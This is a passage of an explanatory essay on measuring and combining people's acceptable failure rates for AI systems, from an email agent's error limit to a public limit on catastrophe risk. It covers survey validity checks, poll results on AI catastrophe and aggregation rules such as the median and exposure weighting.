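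But people often know that they are taking different risks. Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students four common tasks for measuring attitudes to risk, using real money, and worked out the range of attitudes consistent with each answer. On average, the ranges overlapped in 2.8 of the 6 pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 for simulated people who answered at random. The students also rated how risky each of their decisions was, and on average the ratings closely followed the risks they had taken. Students who understood the tasks better were no more consistent, which is hard to explain if the differences were simply mistakes.

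Crosetto, an economist who designs tasks to measure people's risk attitudes, reviewed attempts to fix these tasks in his lecture *Eliciting risk attitudes* (2025). He concludes that correcting for measurement error or for the peculiarities of each task helps only marginally.

Random error and preferences that vary by situation need different remedies. Asking a question several times and averaging the answers reduces random error. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.46, the average of five equally good answers should have a reliability of about 0.81, provided their errors are independent. But if people want different things in different situations, the average may fit none of those situations, so the question should resemble the decision as closely as possible. For Anna, that means asking about her own email rather than about lotteries.

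### A procedure for checking answers

The following checks would suit a survey about the email agent. The first two come early because comparing methods is pointless if the person has misread the question.

| Check | Example | What a failure may show | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension test | "At a 5% weekly risk, in about how many of 100 weeks would a message go to the wrong person?" | Misunderstanding | Explain and re-ask; exclude after a second failure |
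| Dominated option | One agent saves two hours at a 5% risk, and another saves one hour at 10% | Inattention or misreading | Re-ask; exclude if it happens again |
| Sensitivity to the size of the risk | The same choice at 0.1% and at 50% | A fixed rule, or a limit outside the range | Re-ask with more extreme levels, then report an upper or lower bound |
| Second method | Threshold questions, then choices between agents | An answer that depends on the question | Ask about the difference, then report a range |
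| Retest | The same questions one or two weeks later | Random error or a change of mind | Ask what changed; if nothing did, report a range |
| Showing what the answer implies | "12.5% a week means six or seven wrong messages a year" | A number that doesn't express what the person meant | Let the person revise it and keep both answers |

**Comprehension.** Excluding people should be a last resort, because it changes whose views the survey represents. In the British arthritis survey, people with low numeracy had a threshold limit for mild side effects about 8 points lower than people with high numeracy. Removing those who struggle with numbers would have made the average more lenient. Veldwijk and colleagues excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes, but excluded people who took between five and nine minutes only if they also got two of three comprehension questions wrong and showed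 a repetitive pattern in their choices. Requiring several warning signs avoids excluding people who are merely slow or unsure, but it also keeps some who misunderstood. Researchers can show how much this matters by reporting the average with and without the doubtful answers.

One check is to have people choose between two agents when one is a dominated option, meaning it is worse in at least one respect and better in none. Someone who clicks at random will avoid the worse agent half the time. So if 10% of respondents fail one such question, and attentive people never do, about 20% are probably clicking at random. With three such questions, only one random clicker in eight would pass them all. It helps to ask people why they chose the worse agent before excluding them, since they might distrust the better one because its figures look too good.

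In the study by Reed and colleagues, about 39% of patients chose the device with the lower risk of death in at least seven of eight questions, whatever benefit the other device offered. Some may have had a limit below the smallest increase in risk offered, and others may have simply picked the safer device every time. A follow-up question with a much smaller increase could distinguish the two groups. If someone still refuses, the researcher can record that her limit is below that increase, but shouldn't invent an exact figure. Excluding her would make the group's average limit too high.

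Extreme answers in the other direction can be reasonable too. In the British survey, 2.2% of people would accept a 100% chance of mild side effects to lower their chance of arthritis by 40 percentage points. If harm rises in proportion to risk, their answer is consistent as long as they consider the side effects at most 40% as bad as arthritis. A check should therefore look for contradictions rather than opinions the researcher finds odd.

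Changing the unit of use, such as from a week to a year, exposes a contradiction more clearly. Suppose someone accepts a 10% chance of a wrong message in a week but also gives 10% as her limit for a year. A limit of 10% a year is only about 0.2% a week, so her two limits differ by a factor of about 50. The researcher should show her both and ask which she meant. People may object to catastrophes on principle, so contradictory answers about them need different treatment.

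A researcher can also check a person's answers with a second method, but both methods have to cover the same decision, such as whether to use an agent or write one's own email. If Anna's threshold answers put her limit between 10% and 15%, and her choices between agents and her own email put it between 5% and 8%, the researcher can show her the conflicting choices and ask which she would stand by. If she can't decide, the researcher should report a range from 5% to 15%.

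**Retesting.** *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives common benchmarks of at least 0.5 for the correlation between methods and 0.8 for the correlation between results from the same measure on two occasions, usually 7 to 14 days apart. These are useful for judging a questionnaire but not enough for a reliability target, because a correlation is unaffected when everyone's answers change equally. If every user's limit triples between the two occasions, the correlation is still 1. Researchers should therefore also report how much the limits changed.

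Waiting a week or two between surveys makes people less likely to remember their earlier answers, although answers can change much sooner. *How to reveal people's preferences* found substantial differences after 30 minutes for most of the methods it tested, which use lists of choices between lotteries. A changed answer isn't always an error. If Anna's agent sent a confidential message to the wrong client between the two surveys, her new limit may be better informed than her old one.

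A researcher can check an answer by showing the person what it implies. Anna might have thought that 12.5% a week meant one or two wrong messages a year. Once she learns that it means six or seven, she may lower her limit to between 2% and 4%. Her revised answer should normally replace the first, but the researcher should keep both, because a large revision shows that the original question was hard to answer.

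The feedback can influence people as well as inform them. "Six or seven wrong messages a year" may make Anna stricter, while "104 hours saved a year" may make her more lenient. A survey can give everyone both figures and randomise which comes first. Simulated weeks with the agent would be more vivid, but not neutral either. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports that, for probabilities of 5% or less, people's choices from experience and from description differ by an average of 13.3 percentage points.

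Practice can also affect people unevenly. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students choose between gambles, practise for 24 rounds with real dice, and choose again. Many students changed their choices, but three of the four tasks showed no clear overall shift. In the more complicated tasks, students who made mistakes recording their practice results were more likely to become cautious. A stricter answer after practice may therefore reflect confusion as well as learning, so it makes sense to repeat the comprehension test before accepting it.

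### Choosing a setting from a range

A range accurately describes an uncertain answer, but an agent needs a single setting. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) proposes a measure called Preference-at-Risk, which accounts for the error in people's answers by requiring an option to be good enough for the person with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

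A simplified version works for a failure rate. Suppose Anna's answers centre on 10%, with a standard error of 2 points that follows a bell curve. There is a 90% chance that her real limit is above 10 − 1.28 × 2, or about 7.4%. Setting the agent to that level is unlikely to be more lenient than she wants, but it requires some extra checking if her real limit is 10% or more. If a wrong message would be hard to correct, she could ask for a 99% chance instead, which lowers the setting to about 5.3%.

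The margin shrinks as Anna's answers become more precise. It covers only random error, so it wouldn't help if every question had biased her answers in the same direction. She can still correct the setting after using the agent, but a public standard may bind people who never answered the survey.

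## Setting targets for rare and catastrophic failures

Anna can tighten her agent's settings after a few wrong messages, but a limit on catastrophic failures has to be right before the first one happens, because nobody can adjust it after a global catastrophe. The limit will also probably be much smaller than any in the email example, and people find very small probabilities hard to judge.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland asked 933 Australians how safe AI should be. Psychologist Michael Noetel reports three results relevant to such a limit in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

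| What people considered | Result |
|---|---|
| How safe AI should be compared with commercial aviation | 94% expect it to be at least as safe |
| Delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| Accepting a 1% risk of catastrophe to solve climate change and extend lifespans by 20 years | About half would refuse |

Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high, yet many people seem to have both accepted that risk and asked for safety at least equal to aviation's. If half the sample would accept a risk of 1% or more, and only 6% would accept less safety than aviation's, at least 44% must have given both answers. The overlap could be smaller if some of those who didn't refuse were undecided.

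The delay question shows roughly how bad people think a catastrophe would be. If cutting the risk of one from 5% to 0.5% is worth giving up ten years of AI's benefits, the catastrophe is at least as bad as losing 10/0.045, or about 220, years of them. Most respondents would support a 50-year delay, which implies about 1,100 years if the reduction in risk is the same. The question doesn't show the highest risk people would accept, because someone who finds both 5% and 0.5% intolerable would still prefer 0.5%.

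### Why the answers are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from the units. The aviation figure covers one flight, while the forecasts of AI catastrophe that Noetel cites run to 2100, or about 75 years. Someone who takes four flights a year for 75 years takes 300 flights, with a total risk of about 1 in 100,000. If the 1% also covers 75 years, it is 1,000 times that total, rather than 300,000 times the risk of one flight. The 1% is also the chance of a catastrophe, not of one's own death. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the average person's risk of dying in it would be 0.1%, or 100 times the risk from the flights.

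The rest of the gap isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the trade-off included an enormous benefit and the aviation comparison, as Noetel describes it, included none. When a failure is much worse than a success is good, the highest acceptable risk under the break-even formula is roughly proportional to the benefit. Twenty extra years of life is about 1,000 times as long as an extra week. Someone who values everyday AI tools at about an extra week of life could therefore consistently demand aviation's level of safety from them and accept a 1% risk for the 20 years.

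Probably few people reasoned this way. In the study of stroke drugs, patients accepted only 18% more risk for a benefit nearly three times as large, so the size of the benefit probably explains less of the gap than it could under the formula.

The answer options may also have affected the results, but Noetel's article gives neither the options nor the exact wording. If 1% was the smallest risk offered, someone with a limit of 1 in 200 and someone with a limit of 1 in 200 million would both have had to reject it. People may also have asked for aviation's level of safety without having 1 in 30 million in mind. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 100,000 per flight could give the same answer because flying has a reputation for being safe.

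People also have trouble telling tiny probabilities apart. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. The second figure is 750,000 times smaller, so changing the format can produce an even larger gap than the one between the Australian answers.

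These were estimates of how likely extinction is, not of how much risk is acceptable, but the same difficulty could affect both. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee suggested that experts and practised forecasters would be less susceptible. A reader agreed, but pointed out that an effect this large could shrink a lot and still be serious. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes an underlying tendency for people to treat tiny probabilities as zero until somebody asks about them, and then to give them too much weight.

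The units explain a factor of about 300. Either the benefit or the format could explain the rest, and the published results can't separate their effects. Researchers could separate them by describing the same catastrophe, period and benefit to everyone, and randomly assigning people to answer with a percentage, with "1 in X" or by comparison with flying.

### Checking the "4,000 times" figure

Noetel writes that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as flying, according to expert forecasters. He seems to have compared deaths per year. He likens the risk to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day, or one every four hours, which would be six a day. With about 300 people on each, that is 550,000 to 660,000 deaths a year, roughly 4,000 times the 150 he attributes to commercial flights. He evidently didn't make the mistake of dividing the lowest forecast he cites, a 2% chance of catastrophe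 by 2100, by the risk of a single flight, because that would give 600,000.

This puts both risks in the same unit, but the result depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill, which the article doesn't state. At 600,000 deaths a year, the expected total over 75 years is 45 million. A 2% risk produces that total only if the average catastrophe kills about 2.25 billion people. AI would be about 1,400 times as deadly as flying if a catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, and about 14,000 times as deadly if it killed everyone.

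Deaths per year also depend on how much people use a technology. If people took half as many flights, deaths would halve without any aircraft becoming safer. Respondents who wanted AI to be as safe as aviation may well have been thinking of the safety of one flight.

Noetel concludes that even the lowest expert estimate far exceeds what the public will tolerate. This conclusion follows from the comparison with aviation, but much less clearly from the trade-off. If about half of respondents would refuse a 1% risk, the median limit is around 1%, and a 2% risk is only about twice that. However, they set this limit for benefits far greater than AI provides today.

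### What other polls have measured

Most other recent polls measure whether people expect or fear a catastrophe rather than what chance of one they would accept. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. In October 2025, a quarter of Australians told the polling company Roy Morgan that AI presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years. Neither result shows how much risk people would accept, since someone can worry about a risk and still think it worth taking.

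Words like "likely" are also hard to turn into probabilities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered US voters. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps many of the 27% meant "likely" less literally than a forecaster would.

Survey questions that use numbers often include too few small ones. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* defined "likely" as a chance of 61% or more. The survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of one percentage point up to 100%, so respondents couldn't give an answer between zero and 1%. The German survey's questions about 100 cases had the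 same limit.

Some pollsters ask people to choose between safety and other goals, but without giving probabilities. Public First surveyed Americans for the news site Politico in September 2026. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In the same poll, 43% would let the US fall behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead, as Sputnik's *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026) reports. The choice experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly has people choose between rules meant to protect them from harm and rules meant to encourage innovation. These answers show which way people lean, but not how much risk they would accept, since the limit for a person who prefers safety might be a 1 in 100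 chance of catastrophe or 1 in 100 million.

### Comparing catastrophe with familiar risks

Comparing the numbers with familiar risks can make them more meaningful. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, although AI researchers routinely discuss such figures.

A survey could show people several familiar risks over the same long period. Taking 300 flights carries a risk of death of about 1 in 100,000. In the example that Shariff and colleagues gave their American respondents, the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash was 1 in 600. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone therefore exposes each person to about six times that risk. Some of the Australians who accepted 1% might change their minds after seeing this comparison.

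Every example also gives respondents a number to start from. The lightning strike and similar examples may have caused much of the 750,000-fold drop in the extinction estimates, but their effect can't be separated out because the institute changed the answer format at the same time. A limit of 1 in 1,000 will look reckless if a survey's examples are mostly tiny risks, and cautious if they are risks like smoking and mountaineering.

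Respondents can also reasonably want a lower limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe than on a familiar risk such as a plane crash, even when their own chance of dying is the same. A plane crash kills people who chose to fly, and the rest of society carries on, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who never used AI, and their children.

### Choosing among ranges on a logarithmic scale

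On a logarithmic scale, each level is ten times less likely than the one before, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a billion. These nine levels cover both Australian answers, since a 1% risk is the second level and 1 in 30 million lies between the seventh and the eighth. People only have to choose the nearest power of ten, which may be as precise as they can be. A researcher who halves the remaining range with each question can find anyone's place on the scale in at most four questions.

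The ends of the scale can still influence the answer. The middle of a scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion is 1 in 100,000, but if the scale stops at 1 in a million, the middle is about 1 in 3,000. Someone who is unsure and picks a level near the middle will therefore choose a failure rate about 30 times lower on the longer scale. People may also treat a move of one level as a small adjustment when it removes nine-tenths of the risk. The survey about street scenes had sliders with steps of this kind, and some respondents couldn't make sense of the units. Varying the length of the scale at random would show how much it affects the answers.

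The scale also needs a separate option for people who would accept no risk of catastrophe, whatever the benefit. They are refusing to trade risk for benefit, so recording their answer as 0%, or as the lowest level on the scale, would assign them a number they didn't give.

### Borrowing limits from engineering

Regulators could also start from limits that engineers already use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour and two limits from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. These limits have defined units, and regulators have experience applying them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers of the most advanced AI mostly rely on capability thresholds,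 which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. Those thresholds don't set a tolerable level of risk, so limits like those in aviation and nuclear power would fill a gap.

However, a limit designed for one aircraft can allow a great deal of risk when applied to AI. A single system that ran continuously for 75 years at aviation's limit would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of causing a catastrophe. If 1,000 systems did so and failed independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 48%. Over the same 75 years, the nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 per year allows a risk of about 0.75%, close to the 1% that divided the Australians, and the limit of 1 in a million per year allows about 1 in 13,000.

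The disasters these engineering limits cover are also much smaller than human extinction, which would kill about 27 million times as many people as the crash of an airliner carrying 300. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, aviation's limit would have to be 27 million times stricter, and no test could confirm that a system met it. Whether and how much to adjust a limit for the number of deaths is a value judgement, so engineering limits are more useful as reference points for respondents to tighten or loosen than as ready-made targets.

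### Leaving the probabilities to specialists

If tiny probabilities confuse people, perhaps the public should only rank outcomes and specialists should handle the numbers. People can make comparisons fairly consistently. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports a study that recruited 1,789 US adults to choose between pairs of five values for AI, such as safety and honesty. Each of the ten pairs appeared twice, with the order reversed. The 1,649 people in the analysis made the same choice both times for an average of 79% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They took about nine seconds longer on pairs where they changed their minds, which suggests that they found those choices close. But they answered everything in one sitting, so some may have remembered their earlier choices.

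Ranking outcomes by how bad they are isn't enough to set a limit on their probability. Nearly everyone would rank human extinction as worse than missing out on 20 extra years of life, but that ranking is compatible with limiting the chance of extinction to 10% or to one in a billion. To calculate a limit, specialists need to know how many times worse extinction is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends on how the planner weighs extinction against growth, and expertise in economics or AI doesn't give anyone special authority over that choice.

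Specialists are better placed to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but they disagree widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while fellow researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. In a 2023 survey cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power.

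Wording seems to affect specialists too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes surveys in which different researchers answered slightly different questions about extinction. In 2022, the median estimate was 10% for extinction caused by a failure to control AI, but only 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way. The second event includes the first, so the medians can't both be right, although no individual researcher was necessarily inconsistent.

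A better division of labour would have the public help decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable and specialists estimate the actual chance. The public would still have to think about probabilities, but only to make a value judgement.

### Putting the question

Such a question should keep the outcome, the period and the benefit together:

"Suppose advanced AI would give the average person ten more years of healthy life. Over the next 75 years, it might also cause a catastrophe that kills at least one in ten people worldwide. Without advanced AI, neither would happen. What is the highest chance of catastrophe you would accept?"

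The answers could range from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion, with a separate option for accepting no risk. A random half of respondents could first see the lifetime risks of flying and driving. The researcher could then reduce the benefit from ten years to one and ask again. Someone who gives the same limit both times may be expressing general caution rather than weighing the risk against the benefit.

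Even a rough answer could be enough for some decisions. The forecasts and expert estimates that Noetel cites run from 2% to 25%, so they exceed both a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a limit of 1 in 10 million. Anyone who accepts those estimates has little need to know which of the two limits the public would choose. The exact limit would matter much more if specialists came to agree that the risk was between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000.

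## Combining many people's answers into one target

Everyone lives with the same chance of a global catastrophe, so the limit on that chance has to be a single number, however much people disagree. Many AI systems don't need a shared limit. An email agent can follow Anna's limit on errors in her account and a colleague's in his, and averaging the two would suit neither of them.

An AI system needs a single reliability target when people can't have separate settings. A self-driving car can't adjust its crash rate to what each pedestrian would accept, and a hiring system can't apply a different error rate to each applicant, because it ranks them against one another. These systems also affect people who never chose to use them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a technical standard whose list of stakeholders in self-driving cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions and disability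 advocates as well as users.

Even Anna's agent can harm other people, since a message sent to the wrong person may expose a client's secrets. Her employer could set one limit on misdirected messages and let each user choose a stricter one.

### Four rules for the same answers

Suppose five neighbours share a front door, and a company offers them an AI system that lets couriers in but might occasionally let in a thief. Each neighbour states the highest chance of this in a year that they would accept. Their answers are 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 10%, but the door can have only one setting.

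| Rule | Target | Neighbours who accept it | Target if the 10% answer becomes 50% | Target if the 0.001% answer becomes 0.00001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.4% | 1 | 10.4% | 2.4% |
| Median (middle answer) | 1% | 3 | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.25% | 3 | 0.35% | 0.1% |
| Strictest answer | 0.001% | 5 | 0.001% | 0.00001% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if the five answers are imprecise measurements of one true limit, with errors that cancel out. But these neighbours may want different things. The most lenient answer makes up 83% of the total, so the mean is above the other four limits. The strictest neighbour could make her answer 100 times stricter without visibly changing the mean.

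The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together. It treats a tenfold difference as equally important anywhere on the scale, which suits answers that range from one in ten to one in 100,000. But a single answer of zero makes the result zero. Researchers can replace the zero with a small number, but their choice of number partly determines the target. If the strictest neighbour had said zero, replacing it with 0.0001% would give a target of 0.16%, and replacing it with 0.000001% would give 0.06%.

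The median depends only on the order of the answers, so it is the same whether people answer in percentages or in powers of ten. It doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it, or how much the people who gave them would suffer. When there are few answers, changing one can also move the median a lot. If one of the neighbours who said 1% had said 0.1%, the median would have fallen to 0.1%.

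The strictest answer is the only one of the four that everybody accepts, but it gets stricter as more people answer. If one person in 100 would accept no risk, a random group of five has about a 5% chance of including such a person, while a group of 500 has a 99% chance.

Another approach is to decide first what share of people must find the risk acceptable. If four of the five neighbours must accept it, the target is 0.1%. This makes the value judgement easy to see, but the target depends heavily on the share chosen. On the line that Liu and colleagues fitted for self-driving cars in South Korea, raising the required share from 50% to 70% makes the limit about eight times stricter.

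A regulator can make that choice matter less by using two limits instead of one, as in the British nuclear industry. For the front door, a risk above 1% could count as intolerable, because most of the neighbours refuse it. A risk below 0.001% would need no further work, because all of them accept it. Between the two limits, the company would have to keep making the system safer until the next improvement cost too much for the safety it added.

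### Why the median resists strategic answers

Someone who knows that the target will be the arithmetic mean has a reason to exaggerate. The most lenient neighbour could get the 10% she wants by claiming she would accept 47.9%. With the geometric mean, the strictest neighbour has more power to distort the result, because she can answer as close to zero as she likes, while nobody can answer above 100%.

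Exaggerating doesn't work with the median. If the most lenient neighbour claims 50%, the target stays at 1%. She can move the target only by answering below it. An answer of 0.05%, for example, would lower it to 0.1%, further from what she wants.

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a better result by answering dishonestly. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered rules that ask people only for their favourite option. He found every such rule that is strategy-proof, treats everyone alike and is efficient, meaning that it never passes over a target that would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Each of these rules adds some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of voters, to the voters' answers and takes the median of them all.

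Adding fixed ballots can also make the median match stricter rules. Two ballots fixed at 0%, added to the neighbours' five, lower the median to 0.1%, the risk that four of the five accept. Four such ballots lower it to the strictest neighbour's answer. Choosing the risk that a set share of people accept is therefore also strategy-proof, under the same conditions as the median.

Deciding where the fixed ballots should go is harder. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) shows that spreading them evenly is best under certain assumptions, including that people's favourite options are likely to fall anywhere on the scale. Failure rates don't fit that assumption. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the four fixed ballots would be at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the neighbours' target would be 10%, which four of them refuse. On a logarithmic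 scale from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10, the same method gives a target of 0.1%.

### Whether the condition holds for risk limits

Moulin's result requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite target and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. If the five answers were favourites of this kind, 1% would also beat any other target in a majority vote between the two. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median has this property.

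But each neighbour gave the highest risk they would accept, which may not be the risk they would like best. If greater safety had no drawbacks, all five would presumably prefer zero risk. If a safer system also turns away more couriers, a neighbour whose limit is 1% might like 0.1% best. If she knows that the median limit will become the target, she can get 0.1% by falsely giving it as her limit. The median therefore doesn't protect against strategic answers when the question asks for the highest acceptable risk.

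A survey that relies on Moulin's result should instead describe what people would have to give up for a stricter target and ask which target they would choose. It can ask separately about the limits of what they would accept, to find out who would rather have no system than one that meets the chosen target.

Many people's preferences are probably single-peaked once the costs are included. Each further improvement in safety tends to prevent fewer failures and cost more than the last, so at some point another one isn't worthwhile. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) considers the assumption of single-peaked preferences appealing for deciding where to put a school or hospital. It also discusses research on single-dipped preferences, where a person has a least favourite option and likes options more the further they are from it in either direction.

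Someone could prefer both a stricter and a laxer reliability target for a driver-assistance system to the one in the middle. If the system fails often, drivers keep watching the road, and if it almost never fails, they hardly need to. The worst system may be one that works just well enough for drivers to stop paying attention. If people had preferences like this, the median of their answers would no longer be a safe choice.

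Combining answers is harder when people set several limits at once. Moulin pointed out that the idea of a single peak doesn't carry over directly to two dimensions. For example, a bank's customers might each accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed frauds, and taking the median for each limit separately ignores that tradeoff.

Nor does a strategy-proof rule correct honest mistakes. If a low starting number makes everyone's answer stricter, the median becomes stricter too.

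### Adding up benefits and harms

Instead of combining limits, an organisation can combine the benefits and harms behind them. Adding up the benefit b and the harm h from the break-even formula over everyone affected gives

limit = total b / (total b + total h).

Suppose all five neighbours value the door system equally and disagree only about how bad a theft would be. The most lenient neighbour's limit of 10% implies that a theft is 9 times as bad as the system is good, while the strictest neighbour's limit implies a ratio of 99,999. If each neighbour's benefit counts as 1, the harms add up to 101,205, and the combined limit is 5/(5 + 101,205), or about 0.005%. The strictest neighbour accounts for almost 99% of the total harm, so she largely determines the result.

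Now suppose that a theft would be equally bad for all five, and they disagree because some receive far more parcels than others. The most lenient neighbour then accounts for most of the benefit, and the combined limit is 2.6%. The same five answers therefore support two targets, one more than 500 times as high as the other. Anyone who wants to compare total benefits and harms has to ask about both, because the limits alone don't contain enough information.

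Unlike the median, this method accounts for how much people stand to gain or lose. But it requires a unit that matters equally to everyone, and even an hour can matter more to one person than to another.

Adding up harms and benefits across people lets one person's gain make up for another person's loss. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only person who can repair it would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would expose each of 10,000 people nearby to a 0.1% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so adding up the harms favors sending in the repairman. Hansson argues that a rational person may refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him, even though more people will probably die.

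### Weighting answers by exposure

Treating all answers equally seems wrong when some people bear much more of the risk. If the strictest neighbour lives on the ground floor and faces 40% of the risk of theft, while the others face 15% each, weighting the median by exposure lowers it from 1% to 0.1%. If she faced more than half of the risk, she would decide the target alone. Jennings and colleagues extend their results to voters with different weights, so weighting need not encourage people to lie about the target they want.

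The weights are easier to manipulate. People who report their own exposure can exaggerate it, so it is better to measure it, for example by counting the self-driving cars that pass someone's home. But measurements can also mislead. If a person stops cycling because the cars frighten her, her measured exposure falls, and she would lose influence because she took the risk seriously.

If the people who use a system aren't the ones who get hurt, weighting answers by use has nearly the opposite effect from weighting them by exposure to harm. A company that surveys only its customers gives bystanders a weight of zero.

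### Vetoes and the objection to averages

All these rules, except taking the strictest answer, can impose a risk on someone who refuses it. With a target of 1%, the strictest neighbour has to live with 1,000 times the risk she said she would accept, and the fact that 1% was the middle answer does little to justify that.

Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, although other considerations can override it. He argues that giving a veto to everyone who might be harmed, the most direct way to protect this right, would bring society to a standstill because people would all block one another. For example, driving a car slightly endangers everyone in town, and heating a house with coal slightly harms the neighbours' health, so any of them could veto these activities.

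One possible solution is to allow a veto only above a certain probability. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that a theory of rights has no principled way to set that threshold, since even the theft of a pin counts as a violation. A public limit of one in a million may be reasonable, but it has to be justified on other grounds, such as the size of the benefit.

Philosophers have also asked what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two answers. John Harsanyi assumed people would consider themselves equally likely to be anyone, and would therefore choose the arrangement with the best average outcome. For the neighbours, this resembles adding up the benefits and harms. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, which would often lead to a target closer to the strictest answer.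 According to the encyclopedia, the thought experiment probably doesn't help much with actual risks, because the people who have to accept them know who they are.

Hansson proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, drivers expose one another to similar risks, and all of them get to drive. The exchange can also be indirect. Someone may put up with pollution from a nearby factory whose products she never uses, while people near a distant factory put up with pollution from making something she does use.

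Risk managers sometimes accept an increase in one risk if there is an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, a principle called "globally at least equivalent". Hansson's view is more demanding, because it also matters whether the people who face the increased risk benefit from the reduction. A delivery robot that makes roads safer for drivers but pavements more dangerous for blind pedestrians could satisfy the principle and still be unfair.

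Hansson describes his criterion as preliminary. It doesn't include a maximum failure rate, so it is more useful for checking a target than for calculating one. The neighbours could choose 1% and pay for a stronger lock on the ground-floor flat. If the strictest neighbour never receives parcels and the others offer her nothing in return, the group has a reason to choose a lower target or do without the system, whatever the median answer is.

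### Whether discussion makes limits better

People who disagree might settle on a more sensible target if they could hear one another's reasons. The Delphi method is one way to organise this. People answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with 272 AI experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025.

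The rounds are meant to clear up disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions, while anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with high-status members. Saeri and colleagues want to distinguish a stable consensus from a premature one. But their experts estimated how likely and how severe the harms would be, not how much risk is acceptable. Learning a new fact can correct an estimate but may have less effect on a limit that reflects what someone values.

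Repeated rounds also can't correct a problem in the questionnaire itself, since everyone answers the same one. After three rounds, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. Saeri and colleagues warn that slightly different definitions of severity could move some risks across the 10% threshold.

Agreement among the participants is weak evidence that a discussion worked. Suppose the five neighbours hear no arguments and see only that the median answer is 1%, and each moves halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale. Their answers become 0.03%, 0.3%, 1%, 1% and 3.2%. The ratio of the most lenient answer to the strictest falls from 10,000 to 100. The arithmetic mean falls from 2.4% to 1.1%, and the geometric mean doubles to 0.5%.

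Citizens' panels have the same problem, and members who meet in person also lose the protection of anonymity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites evidence that involving affected people leads to fairer and more context-sensitive definitions of a problem. This supports using panels to decide who is affected and what counts as a failure, but it doesn't show that a panel's numerical limit would last.

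Researchers could test the effect of discussion by running several panels on the same question. Members would give their limits privately before the discussion, immediately afterwards and again a month later. If their answers move back towards the original ones after a month, the discussion made them more alike but not more stable. If each panel agrees internally but the panels settle on very different limits, the result probably depends more on who was on each panel than on the arguments. Showing some panels only other people's numbers and others only their reasons would show how much of the change came from conformity.

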